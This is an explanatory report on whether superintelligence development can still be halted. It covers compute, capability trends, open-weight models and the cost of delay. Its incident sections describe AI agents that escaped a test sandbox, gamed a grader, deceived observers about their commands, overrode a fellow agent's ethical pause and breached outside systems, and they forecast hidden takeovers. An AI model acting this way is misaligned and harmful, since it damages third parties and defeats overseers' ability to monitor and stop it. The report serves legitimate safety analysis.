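# Whether humanity can still change course on superintelligence, and what that would require

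## What superintelligence is and how companies are trying to build it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. No one has built it, but several companies are trying to, and the heads of some of them have said for years that the result could end human civilization. In 2026 some of them began to say that development should slow down. Researchers have long argued about whether anyone can still stop or slow this work and what that would take, and these statements have made it a practical question for governments.

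Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would perform about as well as people do across all cognitive domains, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come first. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to stop development before AGI as well, because a system at that level could take over AI research and bring about superintelligence sooner.

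Today's frontier models, the most capable in existence, fit neither description. In November 2026, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, made with the company's model Claude (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities, a sample of its staff's ordinary work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People in the field call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

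### What goes into a frontier model

Developing frontier AI takes thousands of specialized chips. Computing capacity is commonly measured in Nvidia H100s, and sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

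The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues list for R1. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The leading American companies seldom publish the size of their training runs.

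Besides chips, a developer needs data (text, code and images, much of it from the internet) and algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting it. Better data and algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP, which is called algorithmic progress.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Programmers don't write any of this in themselves. The result is a list of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and its developers can explain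 only fragments of how it works.

A pretrained network can continue text but is not yet much use as a worker, so companies train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when a computer can do the grading, for example by running a set of tests on a program the model wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) found faster recent progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. A known failure of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which the model scores well in a way its developers never intended.

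The share of progress that comes from each of the two stages changes over time. In late 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, which has since begun to improve quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text was small. If Mowshowitz is right, a limit that counted only pretraining would have missed most of the progress of those years.

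Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work from it. It also takes chips, and more of them each month, because companies now run models as agents, which are programs that use tools to work through a long task with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

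### Compute and research as the two levers

A company that wants a more capable model can use more compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, or do research that gets more capability from the same amount. Anyone who wants to slow the company down can try to limit either one. Compute is easier to track because the chips are costly, specialized and sold by few suppliers, whereas research consists of people, ideas and, increasingly, software.

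A cap on compute alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms would let companies build better models without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both the size of training runs and certain kinds of research. Limiting compute would also slow some research, since researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and the AI agents that assist them also run on chips. How much the research would slow depends on how much of the work AI has already taken over.

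### Who is building it, and how much of the work AI already does

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models. In an essay on pacing, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated researcher" and that Anthropic's leaders have made similar predictions. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him.

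Chinese companies are some months behind American ones. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That estimate is a year old, and outsiders cannot easily update it because companies keep their best models in-house for a time. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), Anthropic had three internal models in the autumn of 2026 that were better than any the public had seen. Comparing released models could therefore miss part of the American lead, or part of a Chinese advance.

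The best-known measure of what AI can do unaided is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then give AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5, from the era of the first ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had one of about 12 hours, though with wide error bars (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

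From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) reported in a January update of its method. By November the pace had quickened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

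The estimated doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The number is much lower for real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the task length at which the agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's own work at around three hours, about a ninth of METR's top figure. Success also varies widely by job, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are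 Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, cites these figures and similar ones from Google as proof that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. Naam has a good case that the forecasts overstate what AI can do now. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46%, which suggests the agents are still improving, even if some of the rise may come from staff choosing different tasks to hand over.

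AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people, although one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important suggestions, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Models lag most in judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

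Whether all this help speeds up progress is disputed. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the change. Anthropic used that AI mostly to assist human researchers, with little autonomous work.

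OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase. Its internal version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's data are also more open than Anthropic's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to partly take METR's word for the doubling.

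The dispute matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces more capable successors. If each model does more of this work than the last, the next one arrives sooner, and people have less time to check it before it starts on its own successor. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

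### Fears, hopes and doubts

Many researchers fear that superintelligence would escape human control and that people might not survive it. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, is unsolved. Developers can reward good behaviour, but they cannot write a goal into a model's parameters or read one from them. People can catch failures in weak models and retrain them, but a system much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion could prevent that. Scher and colleagues argue that such a system might wipe out humanity, either deliberately, to stop people from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In July 2026 a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did little damage. In *We Must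 Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of models could take over much of the internet. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

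Others expect great benefits or doubt that the danger is near. In the same essay, Amodei also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and every year of delay would postpone those cures. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026), considers AI a normal technology and trusts market indicators over what people in the industry say. The critics in Mother Jones take AI's abilities seriously but question the runaway feedback loop. Recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue, and better AI researchers may not be enough to produce explosive growth. Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. If it does not, AI could keep solving famous problems in mathematics and still need people to decide what to work on.

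### Calls to stop, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the companies did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling models that could. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

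Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not commit them to any specific action, and their companies continued developing AI.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI went much further, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They reason that training selects for behaviour, so an AI may behave well in training because of drives its developers didn't intend. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with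 drives of its own would use the planet's matter and energy in ways that left no room for people, and would win any conflict. They add that its developers could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

Most experts who share the worry are less certain. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, cite many who put the risk of extinction at around 10%. They argue that even this risk would justify stopping. The main question is whether alignment methods that work tolerably on present models will still work on much stronger ones, which nobody can test directly until those models exist.

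Calls for restraint have since spread. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sought a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and in a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to help make it possible to pace AI development.

There are three broad options. One is to continue, with companies improving their models as fast as money, chips and ideas allow and dealing with the risks along the way. Another is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The third is to halt the training and research that would make frontier models more capable, while keeping existing models in use. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for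 decades. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) recounts that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano thinks that on the present course AI could take over within six to twelve months.

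## How to tell whether the point of no return has passed

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent superintelligence or meaningfully change how it arrives. It could pass while every existing AI model still stops when its owner switches it off. If governments would need two years to agree on a halt and carry it out, and the first AI system that nobody could control is eighteen months away, then the point of no return passed six months ago. Its date depends as much on how long stopping takes as on how fast AI improves, so people can push it back by getting quicker at stopping.

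The definition covers two abilities, and people could lose one before the other. Even if they could no longer prevent superintelligence, they might still be able to delay it by a year, or to influence who builds it and how carefully.

An early version of the idea comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he objected to the custom of using world economic growth to track AI's approach. He wanted forecasters to estimate "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk" instead, and expected it to be a long period of declining influence more than a literal day.

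Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the point of no return could pass years before the most advanced systems exist. An AI system would only have to neutralize the people trying to stop it, not win a war against humanity, and in 2020 those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers. If a flawed safety method had produced the system, it could back the many respected people who already said the method worked. A single very capable AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could control a political faction from behind the scenes long before AI was cheap enough to transform the economy. Weaker AI could have the same effect in human hands. A company or government project that dismissed the risks might use its models to win the argument about them, or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer work the problem out.

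Kokotajlo also drew a parallel with European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it, yet world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy and accepted that the point of no return might also come years after growth accelerates. Even so, economic statistics are a poor warning sign, and by the time superintelligence itself appears, it will be too late to change course.

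People could lose the ability to stop in at least four ways. AI systems might keep running against their owners' will. Dangerous capabilities might take so few chips to reproduce that limits on chips no longer prevent it. AI research might advance too quickly for the institutions that would have to decide whether to stop. Or companies and governments might commit so much money and prestige that nobody able to stop would do so.

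### AI systems that people cannot shut down

The clearest sign would be an AI system that keeps operating after its owner has seriously tried to stop it. No such case is publicly known. The closest is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to see their full ability, and ran them on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on these unsolved tasks.

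On July 8, one stuck agent started a message board inside a shared store of software packages. METR investigated with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the board over the next five days. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board.

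METR found that the agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face, although many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many kept going for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents had obtained the flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

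Some agents recognized that they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The attack moved much faster than the people who had to stop it. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on July 11, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company caught the intrusion largely with its own AI. The last hostile action came on July 13, after the company's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

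Neither company yet knew whose agents these were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on July 20 it linked the tests to the Hugging Face breach. By July 23 staff had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the models' weights (their parameters). They found and shut down one more version on July 29.

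The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and they stopped once staff decided to stop them. OpenAI could have done this at any point, but for weeks nobody in charge understood that they should. One internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents and their improvised board, but OpenAI admits in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. The company repaired the package store in early July and resumed testing on July 7.

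The incident is weaker evidence about agents that would try to avoid being shut down, because these agents were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026) noted that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But some of the methods they used to fool the scorer would also fool people. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. On July 19, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

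METR's evidence covers only July 7 to 13 and leaves out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the full extent of the compromise. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

The July incident was not isolated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

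In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, judged that the incident was more than halfway from the simple reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be capable of setting up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. Those agents could recruit later, stronger models, weaken the monitoring and gradually take control of the company's research. Cotra is also unsure that people will get another warning this clear, because agents trying to fool investigators could hide the evidence better.

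"More than half of the way" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for this. The February forecast is about the ability to start a hidden operation, and a takeover would need several more steps, each uncertain. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July behaviour as unsafe, so part of the danger came from running the tests without them. But companies will keep testing models with safeguards off to find out what the models can do.

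As of December 2026, people can still shut AI systems down if they notice a problem in time. That conclusion would change if a group of agents survived a determined attempt to remove it, if a frontier model was found running on computers its developer did not control, or if investigators found that agents had rewritten the logs people rely on. It would also change if shutdown remained possible but became too harmful to carry out, because hospitals, banks and armies all depended on the same models. It would be reassuring if a company ran a series of drills in which it hid rogue agents in its own systems and its security staff found every one within hours.

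### Capability too cheap for chip limits to reach

Limits on chips work only while dangerous AI capabilities require many chips. The limits would fail if someone published a dangerous model for anyone to download, or if better algorithms let a small group train one on a few machines.

An open-weight model has parameters that its developer has published. Anyone can then copy it, retrain it and run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models that are very good at hacking. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is the time defenders have to prepare.

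In general ability, open-weight models lag closed ones by three to four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the gap grows daily until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a lag of about 4.4 months using METR's time horizons.

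Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier in the year, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

It is less clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that it had shrunk, but Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The same lag in months also leaves a model further behind in capability when progress is faster. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model four months behind could handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader could. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it can handle tasks less than half as long. Raschka notes that unreleased models could make the real gap larger.

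Anyone who has a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup for it with 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Control over chips therefore still limits who can use the strongest open models and how many copies they can run. This protection weakens over time, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

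If these lags hold, open-weight models would match the hacking ability seen in July around early 2027, or somewhat later if OpenAI's internal model was ahead of anything on the market. A home computer might run a comparable model by the second half of 2027. OpenAI also expects open models to reach that level soon.

For some harmful uses, the point of no return has already passed. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. No treaty can withdraw that model, because its weights are already public. For building superintelligence, the point of no return seems not to have passed. As far as outsiders can tell, training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, so a limit on large clusters would still cover everyone able to train one.

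That would stop being true if an open-weight model that runs on a handful of machines could do AI research by itself, or if someone trained a frontier-level model using only the chips an ordinary university has. The outlook would improve if the leading Chinese and American developers agreed to stop publishing weights above some level of capability. Any halt would also have to bind open developers, because they would otherwise catch up to the halted frontier within months.

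### Research faster than decisions

To bring about a halt, people have to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it, all of which takes time. The EU's AI Act took about forty months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. At the latest growth rate METR has estimated, the length of task that AI can handle would double eleven times in that period, increasing about 2,000-fold. The trend may well not last that long, but legislators working at that speed cannot know what kind of system their law will apply to.

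Companies can act much faster. OpenAI shut down nearly the whole model family four days after the July 19 alert, but by then its agents had been misusing its systems for more than two months. Outside scrutiny was more limited. The three independent investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published in late August, six weeks after the attack.

Some proposals would shorten the delay between a warning and a response by setting the rules in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a law already specifies which test result requires a developer to stop, legislators don't need to vote again when that result comes in. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, so for now the decision would still have to go through the slower political process.

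AI research now moves faster than ordinary lawmaking, but not yet faster than emergency decisions by a company or a head of government. People still supply most of the key ideas, so progress would slow sharply if they stopped. The main warning sign would be people no longer reviewing each new model before it starts work on its successor. If a company let its models choose the research and launch the next training run without review, outsiders might have weeks or less to respond. If METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete went back to seven months, outsiders would have about twice as long as they do now.

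### Nobody both able and willing to stop

A halt could remain technically possible and still never happen, because everyone with the power to impose it had come to depend on continuing for their money and security. Statements are weak evidence of whether this has happened, since they require no sacrifice. A company or government provides better evidence when it gives up something valuable to slow down.

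There are signs of lock-in. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Open-weight models add commercial pressure. Closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025, but they can charge a premium only while they are ahead. A closed developer that stopped improving its models for four months would be selling something customers could download for free.

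There are also signs of greater caution. Axios reported that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after the Hugging Face incident. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Amodei says it has advocated outside evaluation similar to what he proposed. None of this amounts to readiness for a halt, and delaying a training run is a small sacrifice for a company of OpenAI's size.

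Political commitment is probably the easiest barrier to reverse. Nobody can recall a published model, but in March 2020 governments were frightened enough by the pandemic to close borders and much of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost. Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed of AI takeoff by conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, whether many people are alarmed about the risk, and whether several projects share the lead. By those standards, the takeoff in 2026 is fairly slow regardless of how fast models improve, which leaves some room for opinion to shift.

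It would be a bad sign if a government guaranteed the AI companies' debts or built its defence plans around models that do not exist yet. It would be a worse sign if a second incident, more damaging than July's, left policy unchanged.

### What people mean when they say it is or is not too late

Public claims about the point of no return tend to conflate whether a halt would work if governments adopted it with whether they will adopt it.

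When Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft treaty in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it in place then. They added that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist. The evidence on shutdown and on chips does not overturn their technical claim, which is now a year old, but the treaty would have a smaller margin of safety today, mostly because AI now does more of the research and a limit on training runs does less to restrain such research.

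Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says it is not too late to change course but the window is closing. A campaigner has reason to say this whether or not it is true, because people don't join a cause they think is lost. The head of an AI company has an incentive to say it is too late, because people who think AI is unstoppable won't try to stop it.

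Sam Altman has made the best-known claim that there is no going back. In his June 2025 essay The Gentle Singularity, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. The essay is mostly about how fast AI is improving and how readily people get used to it. Although the phrase taken literally means that a halt is impossible, Altman offers no argument that governments could not stop the work if they tried. In August 2026 OpenAI said that keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed", which it can promise only if it still controls the pace.

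Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it concerns what rival governments would choose to do. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so the obstacle is not technical.

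Amodei and the MIRI researchers could therefore both be right. A halt could work if the United States and China adopted it, but they might never do so. For anyone deciding whether to keep trying, the technical question of whether a halt could work matters more than the political one, because political will can return but humanity probably couldn't regain control over a superintelligence.

### Acting too early or too late

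People may recognize the point of no return only afterwards. OpenAI owned the computers, the models and the logs, and it still learned of the July break-in a week late. Governments know less about any company than OpenAI knew about its own systems, so they have to choose without knowing when the point of no return falls, and ask which mistake would be worse.

Let q be the chance that the point of no return passes during one more year of waiting, and r the chance that passing it leads to a catastrophe that a halt would have prevented. Waiting a year then carries a q × r chance of that catastrophe, or 1% if both are 10%. Halting now means losing a year of AI's benefits and accepting whatever harm the halt itself does. A government that accepts those numbers should halt now if it considers a 1% chance of catastrophe worse than those losses and harms. This calculation leaves out what the government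 might learn by waiting, which could be very valuable, but only if it learns it before the point of no return. Cotra doubts that another clear warning will come by then.

The two mistakes also differ in that governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but they get no second try if they halt too late. Lifting an unnecessary halt would still not bring back the people who died in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured.

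Acting too early can also do lasting damage, which supporters of a halt sometimes overlook. A halt can come before the models are worth studying, which is Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. An expensive halt that appeared to prevent nothing might leave voters unwilling to accept another one when it mattered. A halt that only the more cautious countries observed would give the lead to the less cautious ones. These are good reasons to avoid a badly timed or one-sided halt, but much weaker reasons not to prepare for one.

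A register of chips, tested inspection methods, rehearsed shutdowns and an agreed text would cost far less than a halt, and some would be useful even if the halt never came. They would also shorten the time needed to stop, which would push back the point of no return. If the preparations need two years and dangerous systems are six to twelve months away, as Christiano fears, governments are already too late for an orderly halt and would have to improvise one. If those systems are three years away, governments can finish in time, provided they start within the next year.

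## Weighing what delay would cost against what it would buy

Even if governments can still stop the development of superintelligence, they might lose more by stopping than they gain. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now makes the strongest case against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, over a few decades. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

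Besides losing cures and slowing economic growth, a pause could hand the lead to less careful companies or states, or push the work into secret and military programmes. It would need enforcement, and Bostrom worries that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. Limits on who may train large models would also protect the companies already at the top. Meanwhile the world would stay exposed to war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that superintelligence might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster if AI is a large part of that risk, and to raise it if AI is a small part.

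Supporters of delay want time for researchers to find out why models misbehave and fix it before a stronger model arrives. Companies could use the time to secure their networks, which OpenAI had not managed by July, and governments could use it to write laws and train inspectors. The starkest case comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect human extinction without a delay.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that delay need not mean giving up much. Plan A is a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which the United States and China hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s and spend about ten years using it to solve alignment. Alexander expects AI at that level to cure cancer and bring very fast growth well before superintelligence. If so, a pause delays fewer benefits when the models it leaves in use are more capable,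 and a halt today would leave the world with models that have not yet cured any major disease.

### How much safety a year has to buy

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose superintelligence would end all death on arrival. Counting only people now alive, and each death equally, a year's delay costs 0.75% of them, whereas extinction would cost all of them. The delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

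Whether a year's delay can achieve that depends on how much risk there is to remove. If the risk of extinction is 25%, the year has to remove only 3% of that risk. If the risk is 10%, the year has to remove about 8% of it. If the risk is 2%, the year has to remove more than a third of it, which is a lot to expect from one year of research. The reduction Amodei hopes for from a year or two would easily be enough at the level of risk he has in mind. People who think AI is a normal technology see hardly any risk to remove.

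Counting life-years instead of deaths makes little difference if superintelligence ends ageing, because a rescued 80-year-old would then gain about as many years as a child. It matters more if the medical gains are modest. Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years to the 40 the average person has left. Someone who dies during the delay then loses 20 years, while extinction would take 60 from the average person, so the break-even point falls to about 0.25 points.

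A year's delay would lead to about as many extra deaths if cures spread gradually as if they reached everyone at once. If they spread evenly over twenty years until nobody dies, the delay pushes the whole process back by a year, and the extra deaths are spread over two decades. For someone who discounts later deaths by 3% a year, the break-even point drops to just under 0.6 points. Delay would lead to far fewer extra deaths if the cures never reached many people, or if weaker AI and ordinary medical research would have found them anyway.

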